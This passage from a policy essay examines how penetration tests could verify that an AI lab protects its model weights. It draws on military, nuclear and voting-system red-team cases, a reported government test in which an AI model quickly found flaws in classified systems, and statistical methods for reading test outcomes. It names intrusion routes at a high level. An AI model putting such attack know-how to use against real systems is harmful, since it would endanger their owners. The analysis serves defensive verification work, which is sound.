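The testers rarely had to hide well. One team in GAO's review went undetected for several weeks, and another was deliberately conspicuous and still wasn't detected. The weapons often had equipment that should have alerted their operators. On one system, the intrusion detection software correctly flagged the testers, but it showed a red warning all the time, so the operators had stopped paying attention. On others, the logs recorded the attack, but nobody read them. When a team forced one system to restart, the operators didn't suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal.

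Operators who noticed the testers could not always respond effectively. The operators of one weapon saw attempts to break in and tried to block them, but the testers easily got round the block. Another group of operators needed outside help to restore its system.

These cases suggest that a lab's list of sensors and alarms is weak evidence of whether it would catch a thief, although an AI lab with a large security team should do better than a weapon crew with little training in computer security. The report on a lab test should state separately which alarms the equipment raised, which ones a person read, and which ones led somebody to remove the testers.

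### The attackers that official testers can imitate

The tests in GAO's review were also fairly gentle. Most lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. The Pentagon sorts attackers into four tiers (nascent, limited, moderate and advanced), and the testers tended to imitate the first three. They looked for the easiest way in, so they missed many other flaws. They generally didn't attack industrial control systems, and counterfeit parts were out of scope.

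Some tests also left out networks because of ownership or secrecy. One weapon relied on its contractor's corporate network, which the testers had no permission to attack. Another team couldn't use classified networks to reach the weapon. GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably didn't know the full extent of the problem. Even so, some officials responsible for the weapons complained that the tests were unrealistic because the testers had received too much information. Test organisations and NSA officials disagreed, saying that testers have limits on time and money that real attackers don't, and that the information partly makes up for this.

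The Pentagon's test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reports to Congress every year. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) still lists networks and subsystems that are off limits to cyber testing among the limitations it found. In that fiscal year, DOT&E judged whether 12 military systems could survive the attacks they might face. It rated six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable. The systems that fell short did so mainly because of cyber weaknesses. Over the previous nine years, DOT&E had rated only 40 of 132 systems, or 30 per cent, survivable.

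The increase to half is encouraging, but it could be luck. If every system still had a 30 per cent chance of a good rating, at least six of the 12 would get one about 12 per cent of the time. The office also judges different systems each year, so better ratings don't necessarily mean that the same weapons have improved.

The same office has said for years that the Pentagon needs better imitations of the strongest attackers. In 2018, DOT&E noted that realistic demonstrations against red teams playing advanced adversaries were still not routine, seven years after the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had ordered them. In 2022, DOT&E said persistent shortages of people and resources were limiting tests against imitation state attackers. A year later, it wanted more red-team resources because the military's commands were asking for more realistic threats. In its report for 2025, the office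 still called for fully staffed and trained teams. It also called for more expertise in several fields, including cloud systems and the use of AI in attack and defence, both of which would be essential for testing an AI lab.

Defences improved during this period. Edwards (2019) reported in *DoD’s Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon’s Cybersecurity Posture* that red teams had more trouble breaking into Pentagon networks by 2018. But the test office estimated that the defenders weren't improving faster than their potential adversaries. A red team that finds its work harder may be facing a better defence, or it may have fallen behind the attackers it is supposed to imitate.

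Red teams can have trouble getting permission to test networks even within their own military. The test office has been working with the owners of sensitive networks to get red teams approved on time, and it wants to widen the range of attacks they may carry out during exercises. If American commanders hesitate to let American testers onto their networks, a host state will probably set much tighter limits on foreign testers.

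The office has partly solved the shortage of time by letting red teams stay in a network for long periods. It ran six of these campaigns in the 2025 fiscal year. The teams used access they had gained in one command to prepare attacks on others, much as a real adversary would. In nine other operations, teams tested the physical security of protected buildings, and at several they found weaknesses that could have given an intruder access to the computer networks. A verifying state would learn a great deal from long-term access to a rival's network, but it is hard to imagine the rival allowing it.

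The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines the attackers that nuclear power plants must be able to defeat. This "design basis threat" is a group of well-trained, armed attackers who are willing to die and may have help from an insider. The number of attackers is secret. At least once every three years, a mock force attacks each plant, and it wins if it reaches a complete set of equipment whose destruction could damage the reactor core.

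In the 1990s, these exercises exposed serious weaknesses at about half the plants. The NRC redesigned the programme after the attacks of September 2001, and plants spent heavily on guards and barriers. Since then, the mock attackers have typically won at no more than a few of the 20 or so plants inspected each year. Stronger defences explain at least part of the improvement. But plants also know weeks in advance that an exercise is coming, and the guards at Y-12 showed that defenders can use advance knowledge to do better in a test.

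How a test defines the attacker matters as much as its result. In 2006, congressional auditors examined how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had revised its description of the attack that nuclear plants must be able to defend against. NRC staff had dropped some weapons from the draft after the industry objected, and the auditors thought this made it appear that the NRC had considered what the industry could reasonably defend against, not just what attackers might bring. A host state would have the same reason to bargain for a weak attacker. Another NRC rule excludes the most capable attackers, because it doesn't require plant owners to protect against an attack by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government.

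The NRC counts a pass as evidence that the guards can handle the defined threat, but it keeps inspecting the plant in other ways and runs another exercise within three years. If the guards lose, the plant has to put temporary protections in place before the inspectors leave. The NRC can call an exercise indeterminate when something unusual has distorted it so badly that nobody can judge the outcome. Alder's rules have a similar category for tests with too many halts, and it would make sense to extend that category to leaks and other distortions.

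### What an open invitation finds

Organisations can also invite the public to attack their systems, which gives them far more testers than they could hire. Swiss Post did this in 2019 with a new internet voting system. From 25 February to 24 March, about 3,200 people from 137 countries could try to break in, with rewards of up to 50,000 Swiss francs for the most serious findings. They submitted 173 reports, and Swiss Post accepted 16 of them, all in the least serious category. Nobody got into the electronic ballot box or changed a vote.

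The researchers Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague were reading the system's source code, which Swiss Post had published under restrictive terms and a copy of which had leaked. On 12 March, while the public test was still running, they announced a flaw in the part of the system that shuffles the encrypted votes so that nobody can connect a vote with a voter. Each server that shuffles the votes must prove mathematically that it hasn't altered any.

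The proof depends on nobody knowing the relationship between certain numbers, but the code let the server choose those numbers without showing how. A dishonest operator could pick numbers whose relationship he knew, replace votes and still produce a proof that passed every check. The researchers later found a second flaw, which would have let a server turn valid votes into nonsense while its proof still looked correct.

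A third flaw affected an older version that four cantons already used. Swiss Post withdrew that version from the national vote in May and abandoned it in July. It then rebuilt the newer system, and internet voting returned on a trial basis in 2023.

The 3,200 testers had been trying to get in from outside. Swiss Post correctly said in its defence that the flaw in the shuffle was useful only to somebody who already controlled a server, but the proofs existed so that voters wouldn't have to trust whoever ran the servers. The public test was a poor way to check that protection, however many people took part, and three people with the code and the right training checked it better.

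This is good evidence for giving lab testers design documents and source code. It doesn't show that reading code is always the better method, because nobody reading Swiss Post's code could have found a careless employee or a forgotten server.

In September 2010, Washington, D.C., invited the public to attack an internet voting system that it planned to use for overseas voters in November. Four people from the University of Michigan had almost complete control of the election server within 48 hours. The software mishandled the names of uploaded ballot files, which let them run their own commands on the server. They replaced every vote and found the login details of more than 900 real voters.

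City officials didn't notice the intrusion for nearly two business days, although the team had set the website to play the University of Michigan's fight song to anyone who cast a ballot. The city dropped its plan to accept votes through the website and used the system only to send out blank ballots.

While inside the city's network equipment, the Michigan team saw computers in Iran, India and China trying to guess the administrator's password, which was still the factory default and only four letters long. The team blocked these attempts and changed the password. Automated programs try passwords on machines all over the internet, so the attackers may not have known about the test. But by connecting a weak system to the internet for the test, the city gave them a target they wouldn't otherwise have had.

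A secret lab test wouldn't advertise the target this way. The main risk would be that the lab adds something for the test, such as a decoy server or an account for the testers, and protects it less carefully than its normal systems. The Michigan team was sensible to keep strangers out, but it changed the city's defences without asking, which Alder's rules would forbid.

### An AI model on classified systems, and tests at AI labs

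At a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that Anthropic's model Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. According to AP, he cited General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and U.S. Cyber Command, as his source.

Later that month, a US official gave AP a more limited account. The official said Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had used Mythos in a test, and within hours it had identified flaws in highly sensitive government systems. The official added that the model couldn't necessarily have exploited them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

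The two statements describe very different results. A program that finds a possible flaw in source code has done the first part of an attack. An intruder still has to reach the machine, make the flaw work there, get past any other defences and avoid detection. Many flaws never lead to a working attack. Warner may have condensed what he heard, or the official may have been playing down an embarrassing result.

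The public doesn't know how many systems the test covered, whether Mythos started with source code or network access, or whether anyone was defending the systems. Without that information, the test can't provide a success rate for AI attackers. It does suggest that AI can find flaws in well-protected systems very quickly. In a letter that AP also describes, more than 100 security specialists and executives called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely good at it. If they are right, other attackers may soon have similar help.

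AI labs have published much less about attacks on their own networks. In March 2025, OpenAI announced that the security firm SpecterOps was running continuous simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. The company also raised its highest reward for reporting a security flaw from $20,000 to $100,000. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement what the testers had attempted or how far they had got.

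Anthropic's 2024 safety policy called for periodic, independent tests by expert red teams at the security level it named ASL-3. The company adopted that level for a new model in May 2025 and described more than 100 security measures, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The standard is meant to stop criminals, industrial spies and most insiders. It does not cover highly sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company, so even an excellent test result at this level would not show whether the company could stop them, which is what a verifying state most wants to know.

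No lab seems to have published the full results of a test in which outsiders tried to steal its weights, including what access they started with, how long they had and how far they got. The tests that labs do publish mostly concern how their models behave. Banerjee and Aarne think the industry has not yet fully implemented RAND's protections for weights. Without test results, outsiders cannot confirm this or see which protections are missing.

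Labs have a reasonable excuse for withholding details, but they could publish the design of a test and a broad result without revealing the route the testers took. CISA publishes this kind of information about the organisations it tests without naming them.

### Which results reach the public

A success rate can't be calculated from these cases, because striking results are easier to publish than dull ones. Suppose testers get in 60 per cent of the time, and one success in five becomes public but only one failure in 50. Out of 100 tests, the public would hear about 12 successes (60 × 0.2) and about 0.8 failures (40 × 0.02), so testers would appear to get in 94 per cent of the time. If they really got in only 30 per cent of the time, the public would hear about 6 successes and 1.4 failures, and the apparent rate would still be 81 per cent. With publication this uneven, even a long list of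 famous break-ins is weak evidence of the true rate.

The Michigan team published a paper about its success, but people who try and fail to break into a voting system usually publish nothing. CISA selects the operations it describes for the lessons they offer. It also publishes yearly statistics on more than a hundred shorter assessments, in which the most common way in has recently been through valid accounts, such as those with stolen or guessed passwords. But those statistics mainly rank the techniques that worked, so they can't be used to work out how many organisations kept the testers out.

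Secrecy can instead bias published results towards failed attacks. A government may classify a successful attack because disclosing it would be embarrassing or dangerous, and GAO had to use a fictitious weapon in its diagrams for classification reasons. A company can announce that it passed one test and keep quiet about another it failed. If AI labs begin to publish results voluntarily, their customers will probably hear mostly about failed attacks. The direction of the bias therefore depends on who controls publication.

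Programmes that report every test of a given kind, whatever the result, are more reliable. GAO's review covers the major weapon programmes that went through operational testing over several years, and the Pentagon's test office and the NRC both report annually to Congress. Testers found serious flaws in nearly all the weapons in GAO's review, but most nuclear plants now defeat mock attackers. The plants have had decades to prepare for a defined attacker, while the owners of many of those weapons had given little thought to computer security before about 2014.

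A verifying state should therefore expect a competent team, even one using simple tools, to get into a lab that has only ordinary security. It has much less reason to expect this at a lab that meets RAND's SL4 or SL5, because there seems to be no public test of a comparable system. There is also almost no public evidence of how often a leading intelligence service would succeed where testers had failed. Measuring this would require comparing both kinds of attack on the same target, and intelligence services don't publish theirs.

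Verifier-run tests could produce the same kind of bias. Under Alder's rules, neither government may publish anything without the other's consent, so the public would hear only about results that suited both. The two governments could instead register every test with a neutral body before it starts. Each year, that body would publish the number of successful, failed and incomplete tests without naming the labs. But with only two or three tests a year, outsiders might still be able to guess which lab the testers had broken into.

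## What a successful and a failed test each prove

Even with a complete register of past tests, state A would have to work out what one result proves about one lab. Suppose state B claims that nobody can steal a model from Alder Labs. If the testers take the decoy, they have refuted the claim. Failing to take it wouldn't confirm the claim, even if they failed ten more times, because a better team might have got in, or the same team with another month.

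### Why failures can't add up to proof

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described the same problem in ordinary software. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) asked how anyone could know that his university's machine always multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers correctly. Trying all 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, would have taken more than 10,000 years. Any practical test covers a tiny sample and may miss whole classes of cases in which the circuit goes wrong. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. His remedy was to examine how the machine was built rather than judge it only by its outputs.

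*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes an exception for programs that accept only a limited set of inputs, because a tester can try them all. This exception doesn't apply to a lab, because a thief can combine attacks on its networks, buildings and staff in any order, and can invent new ones.

Herley (2016) formalizes the argument for security in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. An observer can see a system fail, but can never see that it will not fail in future. Herley had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble. Those years don't prove that the password is safe, and they don't refute the claim that a thief will guess it one day.

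Herley's argument implies that a claim must have a time limit before tests can confirm it as well as refute it, so the two governments should write claims such as "20 testers starting from outside will not take the decoy within 12 weeks". He also shows that security requirements tend to accumulate, because a new attack is a reason to add a protective measure but no observation can show that an old one is unnecessary. A host should therefore expect the verifying state's demands to grow with each round, and might insist that every new requirement expire unless both sides renew it.

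RAND's list for SL5 includes formal verification of key hardware, meaning a mathematical proof that the design does what its specification requires. Even such a proof depends on assumptions about what an attacker can't do. *SoK* (2024) gives the example of seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system. Researchers proved that information could move through its storage only as the security policy allowed. Five years later, the discovery of Spectre, a way of extracting secrets through a side effect of how processors work, broke the property they had proved.

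McGraw, in *Beyond the Badness-ometer*, compares standard automated tests to a meter whose scale runs from "Deep Trouble" to "Who Knows". A bad reading is useful, but the best reading only means that the system passed those tests. McGraw thinks such tests work well on ordinary networks, because specialists know how a firewall or a mail server ought to look, and less well on unusual software. An AI lab's office network resembles thousands of others, but its engineers may have written their own interface to the weights. A standard test that finds no way in is therefore much better evidence about the office network than about that interface.

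### What a break-in proves

A successful test proves that one team, with the access it had, could take the decoy at the time of the test. Whether other attackers could do the same depends on how the team did it.

Each of RAND's attacker classes has the capabilities of the classes below it, so if testers imitating an OC3 group break in from outside, OC4 and OC5 attackers could too. But if the testers used an undisclosed flaw that only one or two intelligence services know about, their success proves little about whether criminals could get in.

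If the testers started from an employee's account, a successful test shows only that somebody with such an account could finish the theft. The host can fairly object that the testers had help, but the result is still a concern. A dishonest employee already has an account, and an outsider can try more than once to get one. An outsider's chance of success is the chance of getting an account multiplied by the chance of finishing the theft. If the first is 20 per cent and the rest always works, one operation has a 20 per cent chance of success, but ten independent operations have an 89 per cent chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.8^10). RAND likewise warns that its own scores describe single operations.

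A break-in on a replica proves that the replica has a weakness. The result applies to the live system only if the two have the same software and settings, which the host would have to demonstrate. Some break-ins succeed only because of something set up for the test, such as an account that the lab created for the testers and forgot to restrict. The testers should report whether the break-in would have been possible without the test.

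Most weaknesses also get repaired. After the repair, the verifying state still knows that the lab was open to theft on the day of the test, but the lab can fairly make a new claim about its present defences. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should develop this way, with counterexamples forcing people to revise them. But a repair doesn't return the lab to where it would have been if the testers had found nothing. McGraw asks whether knowing two of five ways into a system is good or bad news. If Alder closes two routes, it stops the thieves who would have used only those two, but finding them is also a reason to suspect there are more.

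Even a genuine success has little value unless the testers can prove it to the other side by producing matching pieces of the decoy and repeating the attack.

### How much a failed test should change the estimate

A failed test is still evidence, and we can calculate its weight with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence. Let p be the chance, estimated before the test, that an OC5 attacker could steal the model. Let q be the test power, the chance that the testers get in if an OC5 attacker could steal the model.

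The test can fail because an OC5 attacker could get in but the testers didn't, which has probability p(1 − q), or because not even an OC5 attacker could get in, which has probability 1 − p. After a failure, the chance that an OC5 attacker could get in is

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)]

If 90 of 100 labs are open to an OC5 attacker, p = 0.9. With a test power of 0.3, the testers get into 27 of the 90 and fail at the other 63. They also fail at the ten secure labs. Of the 73 labs where they fail, 63 are open to an OC5 attacker, so a failed test lowers the estimate from 0.90 to 0.86.

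| Estimate before the test (p) | After failure, q = 0.3 | After failure, q = 0.6 | After failure, q = 0.9 | After failure, q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Two rivals are unlikely to agree on a test good enough to catch nine out of ten weak labs, and even if such a test failed, the top estimate would still be almost one in two. Lowering it to 0.10 would take a test power of about 0.99. The formula assumes that the testers never get in where an OC5 attacker couldn't, which is reasonable as long as the lab gives them nothing such an attacker couldn't obtain.

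The starting estimate matters a great deal. A value of 0.9 is defensible for a leading lab because RAND judged in 2024 that SL5, the level meant to stop OC5 attackers, was not yet achievable. But its experts disagreed. Those who thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation would start at or near 1, and no number of failed tests would change an estimate of exactly 1. Those who thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker might start at 0.1. The two groups could still disagree almost as much after seeing the same test.

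Choosing a neutral starting value may not avoid the argument. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, which deals with events that could happen but haven't yet, warns that different "neutral" assumptions can lead to conflicting advice. It recommends using all the available information and being "candid" instead of conservative. Both governments should therefore write down their values of p and q and give them to the control group before the test. If they waited until after a failed test, the host would have every reason to claim that the test had been powerful, and the verifying state might say that it had been weak.

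### Scope, skill and honest effort

Test power is the probability that three conditions all hold. The scope of the test must include at least one route that an OC5 attacker could use. The team must be skilled enough to find and use that route in the time available. Both sides must also make an honest effort, which means that the testers use what they have and report what they find, and the host leaves the lab as it normally is. For example, if these conditions have probabilities of 0.4, 0.83 and 0.9 respectively, test power is their product, about 0.30.

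Test power is the product of three factors, so it can't be higher than the lowest one. If scope is 0.4, test power would be at most 0.4, even with a perfect team and complete honesty. For a test power of 0.99, every factor would have to be at least 0.99, or about 0.997 if all three were equal.

Scope is probably the lowest of the three, because the rules exclude some of a powerful state's best methods. Real break-ins often start in places a permitted test would not touch. A breach at the password manager company LastPass began with an old flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, according to RAND. Attackers also put spyware on the iPhones of staff at the security company Kaspersky. Testers barred from private devices could have spent months on either company without trying the route that worked.

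Test power also tends to fall as a lab's security improves. Suppose each workable route has a 30 per cent chance of being within the scope and found by the testers, independently of the others. The testers would find at least one route 97 per cent of the time at a lab with ten (1 − 0.7^10), but only 30 per cent of the time at a lab with one. The last routes are also likely to be obscure, which makes them harder to find and more often out of scope. Official testers' high success rates against ordinary networks are therefore a poor guide to the power of a test at SL4 or SL5, where a verifying state would most like to rely on it.

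### What repetition adds

If one failure moves the estimate so little, the verifying state could ask for more tests. When the tests are independent, each failure multiplies the odds that an OC5 attacker could get in by 1 − q, where q is the test's power. At a power of 0.3, odds of 9 to 1 fall to 6.3 to 1 after one failure and 4.4 to 1 after two. The probability falls to 0.11 after twelve failures and 0.08 after thirteen. Thirteen 12-week tests, run one after another, would take three years.

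The tests wouldn't be independent, however, because they would all have the same exclusions. Suppose again that, if an OC5 attacker could get in, the scope includes a workable route with probability 0.4. There is then a 0.6 chance that the only workable routes lie outside the scope, where no permitted test will find them. If the scope does include a workable route, each test finds one with probability 0.75, so the first test has the same power of 0.3 as before.

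| Failed tests in a row | If the tests are independent | If the same scope limits every test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 13 | 0.08 | 0.84 |

The estimate in the right-hand column can't fall below about 0.84. With unlimited testing, the verifying state could rule out every route inside the scope, but the chance of an excluded route would remain at 0.54 (0.9 × 0.6), compared with 0.10 for a secure lab, and 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.10) is about 0.84. Nearly all the benefit comes from the first two tests, so if the two governments can afford a third, they would do better to spend the money on simulating some of the excluded methods.

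Testers' shared habits can also leave weaknesses undetected within the scope of the test. A team that returns next year is likely to overlook the same things. A thousand runs of one AI agent may all repeat the same mistake, so the number of runs is a poor measure of how thoroughly the agent has tested the lab.

### The rule of three, and where it breaks down

If a surgeon has performed n operations without a certain complication, the true rate of that complication could still be as high as about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule for n above 30. If the complication occurs at rate r, the chance of seeing none in n independent operations is (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when r is about 3/n. After 100 operations without the complication, the surgeon can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate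 is no higher than about 3 per cent.

If 3,000 runs of an attacking agent against a lab all failed, the rule would put the success rate at no more than one in 1,000. That might be a fair bound for the next run of the same agent under the same conditions, provided the runs were independent, but it wouldn't apply to an intelligence service that has bribed an engineer. The surgeon can use the rule because future patients will resemble past ones, but OC5 attackers aren't a random sample of the people who have already tried. They choose their methods after studying the target, and they would avoid a method that had failed 3,000 times.

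The rule also provides little assurance when there are few tests. Three failed tests are too few for the short formula, and the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 63 per cent. Twelve failed tests lower it to 22 per cent. Even a limit of 1 per cent, which takes about 300 failed tests, would be too high if a lab faced 100 independent attacks a year. If each attack had a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 63 per cent.

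A host might point to its own clean record instead, for example five years without a known theft. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests that anybody who reads that a drug had no side effects should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long. For a lab, thoroughness is the main problem, because a clean record may mean that nobody noticed a theft. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public.

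Finding nothing is better evidence when the search has covered nearly everything. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99 per cent of residents report no burglaries with one where only 10 per cent have answered. The missing answers matter much less in the first city. To apply this reasoning to a failed test, the testers would have to know what share of the possible attacks they had tried, and nobody has a full list of the methods available to a leading state.

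### Weaker attackers and early detection

A failed test is much stronger evidence about weaker attackers. In *ddj*, a mailing-list reply to McGraw, nash (2006) accepts that no test can cover every attack but points out that the best testers keep up with the latest methods. Their tests therefore cover ordinary attackers' methods quite well.

The verifying state should make a separate calculation for each class of attacker. Suppose it starts with a 0.5 probability that an OC3 group could steal the model, and thinks the test would succeed 85 per cent of the time if such a group could. A failed test reduces that probability to 0.13. For OC4, with a starting probability of 0.8 and a corresponding success rate of 50 per cent, a failed test reduces it to 0.67. For OC5, the probability remains at 0.86. These numbers are invented, but the same 12-week test can plausibly be good evidence about criminals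 and nearly worthless evidence about a leading intelligence service.

This reply is strong because state A may worry more about criminals and small states than about OC5 attackers. If A is itself an OC5 attacker, it already knows better than the test could show whether it can get in, and it is mainly concerned about other attackers. However, OC3 includes disgruntled employees as well as criminal hackers. RAND grouped them because stopping either takes similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. A failed attack from outside is no evidence that the lab could stop an employee who already has access.

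The host may have a better reply if its defenders caught the testers in the first week. Most of the organisations in earlier tests didn't detect the testers. Detection can also work against attacks the lab has never seen, since an intruder with a new way in may still have to move around the network and copy large files.

But one detection is a small sample. Even if the defenders caught the testers on each of five separate entries, the true detection rate for intrusions of that kind could be as low as 55 per cent, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. A more patient intruder would also leave fewer signs to detect.

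Early detection can make a test less informative. If the defenders remove the testers in week one and the test ends, nobody has examined the inner defences. The result is good evidence about the outer defences and the security team, but almost none about whether a thief who got past both could take the weights. The two governments should credit the lab with the detection, then let the testers continue from inside.

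### Measuring and raising test power

Every value of q so far has been a guess, but planted flaws can replace part of the guess with a measurement. A neutral engineer plants, say, 20 flaws in systems within the scope, and the governments count how many the testers find. If the testers find 15, their chance of finding a flaw of that kind, which reflects both skill and honest effort, is about 0.75. With only 20 flaws, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.51 to 0.91.

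Planted flaws don't measure whether the scope of a test includes a workable route, because they are planted only where testers are allowed to look. If testers find 75 per cent of planted flaws, but the chance that the scope includes a workable route is 40 per cent, the power of the test is only 30 per cent. A host that announced it as 75 per cent would be exaggerating it by two and a half times.

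The engineer also has to choose flaws of the right difficulty. If they are too easy, the testers will look better than they are and a failed attack will seem more reassuring than it should. Nobody can plant a type of flaw they haven't thought of, so the method works best for OC3-style attacks. Each planted flaw should lead only to a decoy, in case a criminal finds it first. The control group should hold a sealed list of all 20, so that an embarrassed host can't claim that it planted a real weakness.

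Another method, capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. An ecologist catches some fish, marks and releases them, then counts how many marked fish are in a second catch. Similarly, two teams can search a lab for flaws without talking to each other. If one finds 12, the other finds 10, and 4 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 (12 × 10 / 4). Together they have found 18, which leaves about 12 unfound.

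The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Neither assumption holds for most labs. Two teams trained in the same methods will both find the obvious flaws and miss the obscure ones. If eight of their findings overlapped instead of four, the estimated total would fall to 15. The teams would have found 14 of those, so only one flaw would seem to remain undiscovered, even though the overlap might only reflect their similar training. If neither team finds anything, the method gives no estimate.

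If a lab offers a $100,000 bounty, or reward for reporting a flaw, for a working route to a decoy and nobody claims it for a year, such a route is probably hard to find for people who would rather have the money than use the flaw. Thieves and intelligence officers would rather use the flaw, and an OC5 operation could spend 10,000 times as much as the reward. Bounties are more useful for testing security year-round, since a penetration test lasts only 12 weeks.

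None of these measures covers the excluded routes. Assumed breach does, at least partly, because giving testers an administrator's account can stand in for what a bribed administrator would hand over. Suppose this raises the probability that the test includes a workable route from 0.4 to 0.8. If the other factors stay the same, test power doubles to 0.6, and one failed test lowers the estimate from 0.90 to 0.78. No number of repeated tests under the old scope could lower it that far. Under the wider scope, repeated tests could lower it to about 0.64.

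Giving the testers the design documents also helps. McGraw (2005) considers tests that start from an analysis of the system's riskiest parts far superior to random ones, and notes in *Is Penetration Testing a Good Idea?* that malicious hackers work that way too. Dijkstra's advice to look inside the box is another reason to share the documents.

Giving the testers more access makes their failure stronger evidence that the lab is secure, but makes their success weaker evidence that it isn't. If they can't take the decoy even as administrators, the lab has passed a hard test. If they can, the verifying state still has to estimate how likely a real thief is to gain administrator access. A state that mainly wants reassurance should therefore accept a less realistic test and give the testers more access, while one that wants to prove a weakness beyond dispute should have them start from outside.

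### How quickly a result ages

A failed test is evidence only about the lab as it was during the test. Afterwards, engineers install new software, open new accounts and move models to new machines, and any of these changes can give attackers a way in. Even if the lab changes nothing, the result can become outdated as attackers discover existing flaws. RAND counted 21 high-severity flaws reported over nine years in OpenSSL, a program that many websites use to encrypt their traffic, or about one every five months. Such flaws are often in the software long before anybody reports them, so a test in January could miss a flaw that attackers discover in March.

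New flaws are found often enough to matter within a single 12-week test. Attackers exploited at least 186 of the flaws discovered in 2022, according to user reports in a public database cited by RAND. Of these, 47 were of high or very high value to attackers, which is nearly one a week. AI has since made finding flaws faster.

There seems to be no published estimate of how fast new routes appear at an AI lab, but the rate matters. Suppose an unusually powerful test has lowered the estimated chance that an OC5 attacker could get in to 0.10, and that each month a secure lab has a 2 per cent chance of becoming open to such an attacker. If nobody tests or repairs anything, the estimate rises to 0.29 after one year and 0.57 after three. At 5 per cent a month, it reaches 0.51 after one year and 0.86 after three, the same estimate that one weak test would have given. A three-year cycle, like the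 one for exercises at American nuclear plants, would then be far too slow.

These rates are guesses, and repairs during the year would slow the decline, but the two governments should still treat a failed test as valid for no more than about a year. It should expire sooner if the lab moves its main models, replaces its login system, or learns of a new type of attack that the testers didn't try. Short tests of only what has changed would cost much less than repeating the whole exercise.

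The route used in a successful test stays open until someone closes it, which can take years. The criminals behind the SamSam ransomware, active from 2015 to 2018, used flaws that had been made public between 2010 and 2012. A verifying state should treat a successful test as current evidence until its testers have confirmed the repair.

### Reading the outcome for each class of attacker

The table assumes that 20 people ran the test over 12 weeks and that each side was confident the other was honest. "Could" means that attackers of that class could have taken the model at the time of the test.

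| Outcome | OC1 and OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy taken from outside with known flaws and ordinary tricks | Some probably could | Could | Could | Could |
| Decoy taken from outside with a flaw known only to a leading state | Little evidence | Little evidence | Could, if they have a similar flaw | Could |
| Decoy taken from an ordinary employee's account | Could only with a stolen account | Dishonest employees could; outsiders need an account first | Could, after getting an account | Could, and would probably get an account |
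| Decoy taken only from an administrator's account | Little evidence | A dishonest administrator could; little evidence about others | Could, after getting that account | Probably could |
| Decoy not taken from outside; defenders caught the testers early | Good evidence that they couldn't | Fair evidence against outsiders, none against employees | Weak evidence | Very weak evidence |
| Decoy not taken from outside; nobody noticed the testers before time ran out | Fair evidence that they couldn't | Weak evidence; a few more weeks might have been enough | Almost no evidence, and a warning about detection | Almost no evidence, and a warning about detection |
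| Decoy not taken from any starting point; testers found most planted flaws | Strong evidence that they couldn't | Strong evidence, including against employees with the access tested | Fair evidence | Weak evidence, and none about excluded methods |
| Decoy not taken; testers missed most planted flaws | Weak evidence | Very weak evidence | Almost no evidence | Almost no evidence |
| Test incomplete, with no decoy taken | No evidence of security | No evidence of security | No evidence of security | No evidence of security |
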